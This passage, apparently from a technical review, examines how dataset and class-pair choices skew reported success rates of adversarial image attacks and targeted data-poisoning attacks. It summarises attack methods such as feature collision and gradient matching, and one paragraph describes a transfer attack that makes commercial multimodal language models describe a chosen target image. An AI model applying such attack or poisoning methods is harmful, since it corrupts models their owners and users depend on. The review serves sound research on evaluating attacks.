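A detector's results can also change because the classifier is worse on the second dataset. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports false alarms on 1.7% of ordinary MNIST images and 20.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The researchers blame their CIFAR-10 classifier, which classified only 78.3% of the first 1,000 ordinary images correctly. They may be right, but the comparison can't confirm it because both the dataset and the classifier changed.

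*RobustBench* (2020), the most widely used benchmark in the field, ranks defended models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, most often on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. Lorenz and colleagues argue that these attacks are too easy to detect, and become easier to detect in larger images. On ImageNet with the same limit, AutoAttack both fooled the network and escaped a simple detector in 11% of cases at 32 pixels square, 4.3% at 64 and 0.7% at 128. DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the network, did both in around 50% of cases at all three sizes.

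The effect of image size depends on the perturbation limit, though. With a limit of 1/255 on the celebrity photographs, AutoAttack's success against the same detector rose with image size, from 15% to 34% to 53%. The attacks were also not designed to evade the detector, which is a serious omission given what Carlini and Wagner found. Lorenz and colleagues show that CIFAR-10 results can be misleading about larger images, but their results don't support a simple rule that attacks weaken as images get larger. AutoAttack has remained in use, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) mentions their criticism but still includes AutoAttack as an important benchmark.

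### Stable rankings and unstable success rates

Rankings of models have held up much better than this when researchers changed the data. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested existing classifiers on new images collected in the same way as the original test set. The classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, but their order hardly changed. On an easier version of the new test set, none of the 13 best models moved by more than one place.

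Salaudeen and Hardt made a much more drastic change by replacing all of ImageNet's classes. Their dataset, ImageNot, matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class. They chose the images by their captions on the web, without human labelling. They then trained nine types of network on it from scratch, giving each the same amount of tuning. The networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although their accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a review of machine-learning benchmarks, describes how accuracy also dropped sharply on other alternatives to ImageNet while the rankings stayed stable.

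These studies measured accuracy without any attack. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether robust accuracy behaves the same way. It attacked 706 robustly trained models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classes under 23 changes to the images, such as new photographs, noise, blur and fog. When the attack could alter each pixel only by a limited amount, robust accuracy was on average 18 percentage points lower on the changed images for CIFAR-10 models and 27 points lower for ImageNet models. Models that were more robust on the original images were usually also more robust on the changed ones.

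For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues list results for 20 models. On the changed images, the most robust model's robustness fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, and the least robust model's fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. Ranking the 20 by robustness on the changed images moves no model more than three places. The paper's overall ranking of all the models has much larger jumps, including one from 70th to 3rd, but it also counts unfamiliar kinds of attack, which caused that jump.

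One exception was a defence called HAT, which lost 46 points when the researchers added one kind of noise, while the average model lost 9. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) also warns that a ranking that is stable under mild changes may not hold under slightly stronger ones.

Rankings are also less certain to hold on datasets further from ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt mention earlier work in which rankings didn't carry over cleanly to smaller and older datasets. For models that match images with text, *LOVM* (2023) finds that ImageNet performance doesn't capture how the ranking changes from one dataset to another.

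Some apparent changes in rank are noise. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) compares 16 such image-and-text models on several performance measures. Between two of these measures, 31 pairs of models swapped places. The researchers counted a swap as robust only if the uncertainty interval for the difference between the two models excluded zero on both measures, and only two of the 31 swaps met that standard. They used this test to compare measures on the same data, but it would work equally well for comparing datasets.

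A study should separate the claim that one attack beats another from claims about how often each succeeds. Suppose attack A succeeds 90% of the time and attack B 80% on one dataset, but 50% and 40% on another. Only the claim that A beats B has carried over. We should generally expect success rates to change with the dataset, so authors who claim a particular rate should name the dataset.

Model rankings are more likely than attack rankings to carry over to another dataset. Recht, Salaudeen and Li and their colleagues all ranked models, whereas a paper that proposes an attack usually ranks attacks. Sheatsley and colleagues found that attack rankings could be stable between similar datasets but did not hold on CIFAR-10. In data poisoning, the order of two attacks reverses between CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A researcher who claims that a new attack beats an old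 one therefore can't cite the ImageNot result as evidence that the order will hold on other datasets.

### How to choose the datasets

Researchers should choose datasets based on their claim and on what they think might be causing the result. If a defence simplifies pixel values, its success may depend on the dataset having near-binary pixels. If an attack spreads tiny changes over the whole image, its success may depend on image size. The researcher should pick a second dataset that differs in that property. Sheatsley and colleagues did this well, giving a reason for each of their seven datasets. For example, they included Fashion-MNIST because it has the same image size as MNIST but different content.

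Changing only the suspected property is better still. Resizing, blurring or recolouring a dataset is easy and makes the cause of any difference much clearer. The researcher should also keep the type of network and the training method the same as far as possible, as Lorenz and colleagues did. But altered images may not resemble anything an attacker would meet in practice, so the researcher also needs a natural dataset.

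By this standard, adding CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 usually achieves little. Both contain 32×32-pixel colour photographs from the same large collection of web pictures, and both have 50,000 training images. CIFAR-100 has more classes and fewer training images per class, so a change in the result could be due to either difference.

A detector can look almost perfect on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but do much worse on other images. When Lorenz and colleagues tested their detector against AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255, it missed none of the attacked CIFAR-10 images and at most 0.3% of the CIFAR-100 ones. At the same image size, it missed 11% of the ImageNet images and 22% of the celebrity photographs. CIFAR-100 is a sensible addition for testing whether a result depends on the number of classes, but it gives little evidence about whether the result holds for other kinds of images.

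At least one dataset should be hard for the claim being tested, which isn't the same as being hard to classify. When Ding and colleagues turned Fashion-MNIST into simple outlines of the clothes, ordinary accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but robust accuracy rose from 65.3% to 86.6%. The outlines were therefore harder to classify but an easier test for a defence. For the same reason, MNIST is an easy test for a defence but can be a hard one for an attack limited to tiny changes.

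Researchers should choose the datasets before they run the attack, and report the results on all of them. Otherwise they may keep only the ones where the attack does well, which inflates the success rate just as selecting the best class pairs does. They can still develop the attack freely on one dataset, as long as they say which one.

Researchers also need to decide in advance on the victim models, the definition of success and the limits on the attacker. Several limits are better than one, since every success rate can reach 100% at a single limit, as happened at 8/255 for the celebrity photographs. If they are comparing attacks, they should say in advance what counts as a change in the ranking. A reasonable rule is that the uncertainty interval for the difference between attacks must exclude zero on both datasets.

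Suppose a researcher has an untargeted attack that works on CIFAR-10 and wants to claim that it works on undefended image classifiers in general, but suspects that its success depends on image size. A good plan would be to add ImageNet at 32 and 128 pixels square, and MNIST as the hard case, with perturbation limits from 0.5/255 to 8/255 on all four datasets. Comparing the two versions of ImageNet would show the effect of size, and comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-32 would show whether the result holds for new pictures and many more classes at the same size. If the attack failed only on MNIST, the researcher could still claim that it works on colour photographs at the sizes tested. The paper should report each dataset's success rate separately, because an average would hide the failure on MNIST.

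## How much success differs between class pairs when test inputs are attacked

Even with one dataset and one victim model, an attack can work far better on some class pairs than on others. In one test on CIFAR-10, turning a car into a deer took more than nine times as many queries as turning a dog into a cat.

### Why pairs differ

A classifier usually computes a score for every class and chooses the class with the highest one. In a linear classifier, the simplest kind, the score for class k is zₖ(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ, where x is the list of pixel values, wₖ a list of weights and bₖ a constant. To move an image from source class s to target class t, the attacker has to raise the target's score above the source's. The smallest change that does this has the length

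d(s, t) = [z_s(x) − z_t(x)] / ‖w_s − w_t‖

This is the distance from the image to the boundary between the two classes. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 8 for cat, 6 for dog and 1 for truck, and the denominator is 4 for dog and 5 for truck. The distances are 0.5 and 1.4, so an attacker who can move the image by at most 1 can reach dog but not truck. Real networks aren't linear, but the formula is a fair approximation for small changes. The target class also has to outscore every other class, which can make the true distance longer.

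The success rate for a class pair is roughly the share of source images that can be misclassified as the target with a change within the attacker's limit, provided the attack is good enough to find that change. Every pair's rate is near 0% when the limit is tiny and near 100% when it is huge, so the differences between pairs disappear.

Images from some source classes are hard to push into any other class because the network is very confident about them, which is a source effect. A target effect occurs when images from many classes are easily pushed into the same one. For example, Zhou, Pei and Zhan (2022), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Samples Based on Non-semantic Feature Clusters Substitution*, show a picture of a forest with no deer in it that a CIFAR-10 network classified as a deer, so forest-like texture might push many different images towards deer. Other differences are specific to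 one pair. Cats and dogs share fur, ears and poses, so a picture of a cat probably has a fairly high dog score before any attack.

The success rate p for a pair can be split up accordingly:

p(s, t) = m + a_s + b_t + c_st

Here m is the average success rate over all pairs, a_s is the source effect, b_t is the target effect, and c_st is whatever is left for that pair. If m is 50%, cat as a source adds 10 points and dog as a target adds 5, we would expect the attack to succeed 65% of the time from cat to dog. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the pair effect is 25 points. When pair effects are small, a researcher can test a few pairs per class and predict the rest fairly well, but when they are large, the prediction for any untested pair could be far off.

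### The 90 pairs of MNIST

Papernot and colleagues ran the classic full sweep of class pairs. Their attack calculates how changing each pixel would affect the score of every class. It picks two pixels that together raise the target class's score and lower the total of the others, sets both to their maximum value, and repeats. The attack stops when the network outputs the target class or 14.5% of the 784 pixels have been changed. Successful attacks changed about 32 pixels on average.

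They compared pairs using the 90,000 attempts on digits from the MNIST test set. They show the success rate for each pair as a shade in a grid and name the digits that stood out, but do not identify an easiest or hardest pair.

| Role of the digit | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 1, 7, 9 | 0, 2, 8 |
| Target | 0, 8, 9 | 1, 7 |

If source and target effects were additive, the hardest pairs would be those from 0, 2 or 8 to 1 or 7. Some pairs could be very weak despite the high overall rate of 97.05%. With equal numbers of attempts per pair, that rate would be consistent with two pairs on which the attack never worked and an average above 99% on the other 88.

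A second grid shows the distortion, the average share of pixels that successful attacks changed. Pairs with high distortion tended to have low success rates, because more of their attempts reached the 14.5% cap. Target 1 had the highest distortions and the lowest success rates.

The attack itself may explain much of this pattern. It can only brighten pixels, which on MNIST means adding ink. A 1 has little ink, so an attacker can easily build it up into another digit, but can't erase most of a 0 to leave a 1. A 1 might be an easy target for an attack that darkened pixels, so the brightening results alone don't show that 1 is a robust class. Papernot and colleagues also tried a darkening version, which succeeded on 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, but they don't break that result down by pair.

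They offer a different explanation, based on how the class probabilities changed during the attack. In pairs with high distortion, the attack needed more changes to move an image out of its source class, but about the same number of further changes to reach the target. They connect this with the network's greater confidence in some source classes. That can't fully explain the differences, since the hardest column in the grid belongs to a target class. The attack aims at its target from the first step, so the target can also affect how quickly an image leaves its source class.

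Papernot and colleagues combined success and distortion in one measure, which they call hardness:

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

where τ is the success rate and ε the average distortion at that success rate. In practice, they ran the attack with nine different caps on distortion, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, with 9,000 attempts at each cap. Every cap k gives a pair of values (εₖ, τₖ), and the trapezoidal rule approximates the integral:

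H(s, t) ≈ Σ (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ)(εₖ₊₁ + εₖ)/2

Suppose three increasing caps give success rates of 20%, 60% and 100% for one pair, with average distortions of 1%, 2% and 4% of pixels. The pair's hardness is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, also in percent of pixels. A pair that needs more distortion for the same success rates gets a higher value.

However, hardness can understate how difficult a pair is to attack, because the integral stops at the highest success rate reached. Suppose the success rates for another pair are 20%, 30% and 30%, with distortions of 2%, 3% and 3%. The attack fails on 70% of the images even at the loosest cap, but the hardness is only 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. This probably mattered little on MNIST, where almost every attempt eventually succeeded. Where more attacks fail, researchers should report the final success rate alongside hardness.

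Computing hardness requires running the attack, so Papernot and colleagues looked for a way to predict hardness beforehand. Their "adversarial distance" is one minus the share of pixels (in practice, pairs of pixels) that the attack could usefully change at its first step. Averaged over 1,000 digits, it gave a grid that resembled the hardness grid. A defender could use it to find vulnerable pairs with less computation, but the evidence is a visual comparison of the two grids for one network and one attack.

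### One-pixel attacks and scratches on CIFAR-10

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, let the attacker change only one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. They took 500 random test images for each of three networks and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the other nine classes. That makes 4,500 attempts per network, or about 50 per pair of original and target classes.

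| Network | Targeted success rate | Successes per pair, on average | A hard source | A hard target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 2.9% | 1.5 | Truck | Bird |
| NiN | 5.9% | 3.0 | Truck | Truck |
| VGG-16 | 22.8% | 11.4 | Car | Ship |

On VGG-16, dog to cat was one of the easiest pairs and dog to ship one of the hardest. The hard classes differ between networks, but some of that difference may be chance. AllConv averaged 1.5 successes per pair, so we would expect about 20 of the 90 pairs to have none even if every pair were equally vulnerable. The VGG-16 results are much more informative because the attack succeeded more often.

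When Wang and colleagues attacked only the background of each image, the class pairs that had been especially vulnerable no longer stood out. This suggests that differences between pairs come mostly from the object itself, although background attacks also succeeded much less often (8.8% on VGG-16), which makes such differences harder to see.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, had already counted class pairs for an untargeted attack that changes five pixels. They treat the counts as an indirect map of the distances between classes, since an untargeted attack tends to end in the nearest wrong class. Cat to dog was common on all three of their networks, and the map was roughly symmetric. But the attacker accepted any wrong class, so if most cats become dogs, the counts don't show how hard it would have been to turn those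 cats into frogs.

Su and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could use the map to find an indirect route between two classes. On one network, getting a plane classified as a truck seemed easier by first getting it classified as a ship. This might help a search algorithm that gets stuck, but it can't make new attacks possible within a fixed limit on how much the image may change, because a given final image differs from the original by the same amount whichever route the attacker took.

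Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019) give the most detailed published figures in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*. Their attack draws straight or curved scratches on an image and adjusts the colours by repeatedly querying the network. To compare class pairs, they attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 for each target class, and recorded the average number of queries a successful attack needed. The lowest average was 677, for dog to cat, and the highest was 6,393, for car to deer.

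Deer was the easiest source class, at 1,607 queries on average, while car and truck were the hardest, at over 4,300 each. Ship was by far the hardest target. These results partly agree with the one-pixel results on VGG-16, where car was also a hard source, ship a hard target and dog to cat an easy pair.

When the formula with m, a_s and b_t is fitted to the 90 averages, using queries in place of success rates, the source and target alone explain about 62% of the variance. The other 38% is a mixture of pair effects and noise, and the noise could be considerable with only five or six images per pair. The table compares some of the measured averages with the fit's predictions.

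| Pair | Average queries | Prediction from source and target |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to cat | 677 | 1,900 |
| Ship to plane | 704 | 1,600 |
| Plane to ship | 3,157 | 4,200 |
| Truck to car | 1,400 | 3,800 |
| Car to truck | 2,462 | 4,700 |
| Car to deer | 6,393 | 4,700 |

Changing a plane to a ship took over four times as many queries as changing a ship to a plane. Most of this difference is due to the target class rather than the pair, as ships were hard to reach from any class and planes were easy. Both directions were easier than predicted. Cars and trucks show the strongest pair effect in the table, with well over 2,000 fewer queries than predicted in each direction.

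These figures leave out failed attempts, so the average number of queries may look low for a hard pair if the attack succeeds on only its two easiest images. Jere and colleagues also let the scratches take pixel values outside the normal range in this test, so an attacker couldn't always display or print the resulting images.

### Are similar classes easier to confuse?

The scratch results mostly support what many people would expect, that an attacker can turn a cat into a dog more easily than into a truck. Attacks took an average of about 1,800 queries between two animals, about 2,400 between two vehicles, and about 3,500 between an animal and a vehicle.

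Jere and colleagues looked for the same pattern using WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning, and conjectured that more similar classes are typically easier to attack. They also warned that WordNet isn't a sufficient measure. Its similarity score is higher for bird and frog (0.250) than for bird and plane (0.067), but turning a bird into a frog took 1,764 queries and turning it into a plane took only 889. Photographs of birds and planes often have sky in the background, which may affect a network's output more than birds and frogs both being animals. WordNet's similarity score is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why turning a ship into a plane was so much easier than the reverse.

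Zhou and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for an attack that replaces an image's style, such as its colours and textures, with that of an image from the target class. The attack sets no fixed limit on the pixel changes. They infer that it works best when the target's style differs greatly from that of the other classes. For each target class, the table compares their success rate with the scratch attack's average number of queries.

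| Target | Scratch attack, queries | Style attack, ordinary ResNet-18 | Style attack, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,970 | 46% | 19% |
| Plane | 2,004 | 74% | 47% |
| Bird | 2,152 | 59% | 48% |
| Cat | 2,329 | 57% | 35% |
| Dog | 2,518 | 47% | 42% |
| Frog | 2,926 | 91% | 66% |
| Truck | 2,935 | 90% | 62% |
| Horse | 3,220 | 50% | 25% |
| Deer | 3,328 | 72% | 65% |
| Ship | 4,222 | 61% | 32% |

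Car was the easiest target for the scratch attack and the hardest for the style attack on the ordinary ResNet-18. Across the ten classes, the rank correlation between how easily the two attacks reach each target is about −0.3. With only ten classes, that could easily be chance, but the results show no sign that targets that are easy for one attack are easy for another.

The difference plausibly arises because an attacker who can make only small changes depends on the target being close, while one who can repaint the whole image needs a target whose style is strong enough to override the object's shape. A distinctive style may be better for that.

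However, Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how similar the styles were, and some of their results fit the explanation badly. Trucks and cars look alike, but truck was one of the easiest targets and car the hardest. The success rate for cat was 60% on one undefended network and 9% on another, which the style of cats alone can't explain. Their rates are also averages over all sources, so we can't tell from them whether the attack works better on dissimilar pairs.

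Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have…*, provide clearer evidence that the best source depends on the target. Their attacker has a substitute model trained on different classes from the victim's. To make the victim classify an image as a snake, the attacker perturbs it towards lizard, the substitute's nearest class. For a beetle, the attacker uses a general insect class.

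Averaged over six victim models, attacks targeting the snake class succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures and 32% of clothing pictures. Attacks targeting the beetle class did best on terriers, at 51%, and worst on fungi, at 16%. Monkey wasn't the best source class for both targets, so differences between source classes alone can't explain the results. Similarity between source and target doesn't explain them either, since the beetle attacks succeeded more often on terriers than on butterflies, which look more like beetles.

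Inkawhich and colleagues also tested how much an attack benefits when the substitute's class resembles the target class. Pushing images towards small vehicles made the victim models classify them as large vehicles 65% of the time. Pushing them towards boats worked only 2% of the time, even though the victim models often classified ordinary boat images as large vehicles. A close match between classes was therefore not enough for success, though the researchers suspect it is necessary.

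The most recent evidence concerns multimodal language models, which describe an image in words instead of choosing from a list of classes. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that alters a source image so that a model would describe a chosen target image instead. With the same 1,000 image pairs used on six open models and six commercial ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the attack succeeded on between 67% and 91% of the pairs, depending on the model.

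They then used CLIP to measure how similar the unaltered source and target images were. On all 12 models, the average similarity was slightly higher for successful attacks than for failed ones. For the commercial models it was 0.475 against 0.466, and the gap for each model was between 0.004 and 0.015. The agreement across models is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, because the same few unusual image pairs could have influenced all of them.

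Jia and colleagues' definition of success could also produce such a gap. GPT-4o compares the victim model's descriptions of the altered image and the target image, and a similarity score of at least 0.5 counts as a success. If the source and target images already have similar subjects, the descriptions may reach that score even when the attack has little effect. Jia and colleagues call the association descriptive and don't claim that similarity causes success. Running the same judge on the unaltered source images would show how many pairs pass without any attack.

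Class similarity therefore gives a reasonable first guess of how often an attack that makes small changes will succeed, at least on CIFAR-10, but it is a poor substitute for testing. Testing only similar pairs will probably overestimate such an attack's success rate, and testing only distant pairs, as in the 2016 transfer study with hand-picked targets, will probably underestimate it.

### Robust accuracy class by class

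Robust accuracy can also differ between classes. The class-wise robust accuracy R_s is the share of images from class s that the model still classifies correctly under an untargeted attack. R_s does not measure which classes the model assigns to the images it misclassifies.

Targeted success rates limit what R_s can be. Suppose we count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, and the untargeted attacker tries every target in turn. Then

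max_t p(s, t) ≤ 1 − R_s ≤ Σ_t p(s, t)

If attacks toward each of nine target classes succeed on 10% of a source class's images, the robust accuracy of the source class could be anywhere from 10%, if each target's attacks succeed on different images, to 90%, if they all succeed on the same ones.

In the one-pixel tests, attacks on the same image often succeeded for several target classes. On VGG-16, 44.6% of images could be attacked successfully for at least one target, and for these images the attack succeeded on an average of 4.6 of the nine targets. On AllConv, the figures were 12.6% and 2.1. A researcher can therefore calculate class-wise robust accuracy from a sweep that records the results for each image, but not from a table of success rates for class pairs alone.

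Adversarial training lowers attack success rates without making the classes equally safe. Papernot and colleagues retrained their MNIST network with 18,000 adversarial examples added, which reduced the attack's success rate by 7.2% and raised the average distortion by 37.5%, but they don't break these results down by class. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the style attack's average success rate was 65% on the ordinary ResNet-18 and 44% on the adversarially trained network, but the gap between the easiest and hardest target classes barely changed, from about 45 points to about 47.

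The apparent benefit of adversarial training also varied with the target. The attack's success fell by 29 points for ship but by only 5 for dog. A researcher who tested only one of these targets would have concluded that adversarial training cuts the attack's success nearly in half if the target was ship, or makes almost no difference if it was dog.

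## How the choice of class pair affects data poisoning results

Each data poisoning attempt normally requires retraining a network, so poisoning studies have far fewer attempts to spread over class pairs than studies that attack test images.

### How targeted poisoning works

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify one particular photograph of a plane as a frog. The altered training images, called poisons, usually come from the class the attacker wants, so here they would be pictures of frogs, still labelled as frogs.

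Poisoning papers call the chosen image the target and its true class the target class. This section keeps the report's earlier terms, so plane is the source, frog is the target, and the class pair is plane to frog.

The best-known attack is feature collision, which Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Let f(x) be the features of image x, the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. If t is the photograph of the plane and b an ordinary picture of a frog, the attacker looks for the poison p that minimises

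‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

The first term gives the poison p almost the same features as the plane. The second keeps p looking like the frog, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The victim then trains on p with the label "frog". This training shifts the boundary between the classes until p is on the frog side, and the plane usually ends up there too.

Feature collision works best when the victim retrains only the last layer, because the features then stay fixed. Shafahi and colleagues found that when the victim retrains every layer, the features can change so that the network separates the poison from the target airplane image again.

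Later attacks use several poisons together. The convex polytope attack in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu et al., 2019) surrounds the plane's features with those of the poisons, so any linear classifier that labels all the poisons as frogs must also label the plane as a frog. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) improves on this attack, with a success rate about 50% higher against some victim models. The gradient matching attack in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) is meant for networks trained from scratch. Its poisons push the network's weights in the direction that a mislabelled copy of the plane would.

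A tester normally has to make new poisons for each chosen image and class pair, then train a victim model on them. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 60 to 72 seconds for attacks on a network's last layer, but up to 1 hour 40 minutes for experiments that trained a CIFAR-10 network from scratch. They left out convex polytope because a single attack took over an hour. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) needed about six hours on one graphics processor to make 500 poisons.

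### The first class pairs

Shafahi and colleagues could run many attacks when they retrained only the last layer. They targeted 1,099 pictures of dogs and fish, one at a time, and succeeded every time. These attacks cover many images but only two class pairs, dog to fish and fish to dog. The task was also unusually easy to poison, because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801) and could therefore fit the label of every poison. The researchers warn that a 100% success rate isn't generally possible.

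In a study that retrained every layer on CIFAR-10, the first experiment used plane and frog, chosen at random. According to Huang and colleagues, the full comparison used plane to frog and bird to dog, with 30 images for each pair. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) reports that the convex polytope paper used 50 trials per experiment, all on frog to ship.

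If an attack's true success rate is 60%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 30 independent trials and 7 with 50. These studies therefore had wide error bars even for the pairs they tested.

### One hundred random trials

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per experiment. For each trial, they randomly chose one of ten trained networks, an image to attack, a target class and the training images to poison. Apart from this sampling, their first experiments recreated the conditions of the original papers. The feature collision attack succeeded in 92% of trials and the convex polytope attack in 88%. Two backdoor attacks, which poison the training data and add a visible mark to the test image, succeeded in 86% and 69% of trials.

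In tests that changed one condition at a time, feature collision's success rate fell to 4% when a ResNet-18 replaced the small network used in the original paper, and to 7% when the target image was mirrored before testing.

Because the original papers used such different conditions, Schwarzschild and colleagues also designed a benchmark that uses the same random choices for every attack and limits the change to each pixel to 8/255. The table leaves out the backdoor attacks. In the "last layer" columns, the attacker knew the network that the victim would retrain.

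| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, last layer | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 1.3% | 49% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 0.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 2.3% | 100% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | 26% | – | 32% |

Feature collision does worse than convex polytope on CIFAR-10 (22% against 33%) but better on TinyImageNet (49% against 14%). The dataset may not explain this reversal, because the tests also differed in other ways. The CIFAR-10 test used a ResNet-18 and 25 poisons among 2,500 training images, while the TinyImageNet test used a VGG16 and 250 poisons in a much larger training set.

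The number of poisons alone could explain the reversal. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried 250 poisons on CIFAR-10, and feature collision led there too, by 93% to 49% when the training set stayed at 2,500 images and by 14% to 2% when it grew to 25,000.

Convex polytope's lead in the main CIFAR-10 test is also uncertain, because the 11-point gap is only about 1.8 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. An appendix table gives 16% and 24% for what appears to be the same test, an even weaker lead. The two rows therefore show only that the ranking depends on the test conditions, not that changing the dataset reverses it.

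The last column is less precise than the others because it comes from only 25 trials. In that column, bullseye polytope's 12-point lead over gradient matching is smaller than one standard error.

### Were the original pairs misleading?

Schwarzschild and colleagues criticise the earlier papers for testing only specific class pairs. They write that success rates depend heavily on the pair and "change dramatically" when the pairs are random. In their appendix, they test this by running each attack 100 times on its original pair. The table shows the results with the reported standard errors.

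| Attack | Original pair | Success on original pair | Success on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Plane to frog | 80% ± 4.0 | 92% ± 2.7 |
| Convex polytope | Frog to ship | 83% ± 3.8 | 88% ± 3.3 |

The standard error of the difference for feature collision is √(4.0² + 2.7²), or 4.8 points, so the 12-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference. For convex polytope, the 5-point gap is about 1.0 standard error and could easily be due to chance.

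Neither change seems large, especially compared with the 88 points that feature collision lost when the network changed. In both cases the original pairs were harder to attack, so any distortion from the earlier researchers' choice of pairs would have made their attacks look weaker.

Schwarzschild and colleagues could still be right that success depends heavily on the class pair. Their test compares one pair with the average over many, and one pair can be close to the average even if the others vary widely. To measure that variation, they would have had to report results for many pairs separately.

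Huang and colleagues tested their MetaPoison attack on all 100 combinations of source and target class in CIFAR-10. In ten of these, the source and target were the same class, so the attack counted as a success whenever the network classified the image correctly. That leaves 90 real class pairs. For each combination, they attacked five images and trained two networks from scratch per image, or 1,000 networks in total.

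The attack had some success on every class pair. The two usual pairs, plane to frog and bird to dog, were about average in difficulty, with bird to dog slightly easier. Truck was the hardest source and the hardest target. Frog was the easiest source, while car, cat, deer, frog and horse tied as the easiest targets.

This is the best evidence that the customary pairs weren't badly chosen, but it has limits. To save time, Huang and colleagues trained on only a tenth of CIFAR-10 and let the attacker poison 10% of that subset. That is about 500 images, roughly the size of one class in the subset, so the attacker could probably alter almost every image in the target class. Differences between pairs might be larger or smaller with a more realistic number of poisons.

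Five images per pair are also too few to rank the pairs. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues used poisoned frog images to attack 20 plane images, and the success rate varied greatly from plane to plane. They concluded that success depends more on the chosen image than on the class pair. If so, a pair in the sweep could look hard to attack because its five images were hard to attack.

### Ten random cases

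Geiping and colleagues warn that testing only selected pairs risks misestimating the overall success rate. They consider a full sweep infeasible for all but the simplest datasets, and use a random sample instead. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Randomly choose a source class, a target class, an image to attack and the training images to poison. Repeat this to get ten cases.
2. Make one poisoned dataset for each case.
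3. Train eight new networks on each poisoned dataset (one for ImageNet), and calculate the share that assign the chosen image to the target class.
4. Report the mean of the ten shares and its standard error.

Repeated training matters because the same poisons can work on one network and fail on another that started from different random weights. Geiping and colleagues also chose their attack's settings on different random cases from the ones they report for CIFAR-10, so they couldn't tune it to the reported cases. They compare attacks on the same ten cases.

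Ten cases give only a rough estimate. One weaker version of the attack had a mean success rate of 32.5% across 80 networks, with a standard error of 12.3 points. Eighty independent trials would have had a standard error of about 5 points. Networks trained on the same case tend to give the same result, so the 80 networks were only about as informative as 15 independent trials.

Ten cases also cover at most ten of CIFAR-10's 90 class pairs. The sample that Geiping and colleagues list has no deer or horses in either role, and no case with car as the target. These are three of the five easiest target classes in the MetaPoison sweep. The omissions happened by chance, but they affect every study that reuses the list. Geiping and colleagues encourage later researchers to draw new pairs, and more of them if they have the computing power, so that attacks don't overfit to the listed ones.

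Small samples have remained common. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) average over ten random pairs. With 50 poisons on CIFAR-10, they report success rates of 70% for their new attack and 20% for gradient matching. That gap is convincing even with ten pairs. But many of their results are multiples of 10%, which suggests a single outcome per pair. On ImageNet, their attack's success rate rises from 40% with 50 poisons to 50% with 100, which may be a difference of one case.

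### Easy and hard images

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger test of gradient matching. They took the first 100 plane images in the CIFAR-10 test set and tried to get each one classified as each of the other nine classes, giving 900 combinations of image and target class. They ran eight trials for each combination, with 1% of the training data poisoned.

The attack's mean success rate was 78.94%. It succeeded in all eight trials for 58.67% of the combinations, and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17.44% of them. The combinations where it failed at least once therefore had an average success rate of about 49%.

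To predict which images are hard to poison without running an attack, Xu and colleagues trained networks on clean data and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly. They call this share ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA:

EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[fₘₙ(x) = y]

Here fₘₙ is network m after n passes through the training data, x is the image and y is its true class. On CIFAR-10 they used 100 networks and 40 passes, so each image's EPA summarises 4,000 predictions. They expected images with a high EPA to be hard to poison, because the network recognises them early and consistently. An image whose predicted class keeps changing is probably close to a class boundary already.

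The table compares the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. The first row covers planes only.

| Attack | Highest EPA | Lowest EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, from scratch | 47% | 94% |
| Bullseye polytope, last layer | 50% | 95% |
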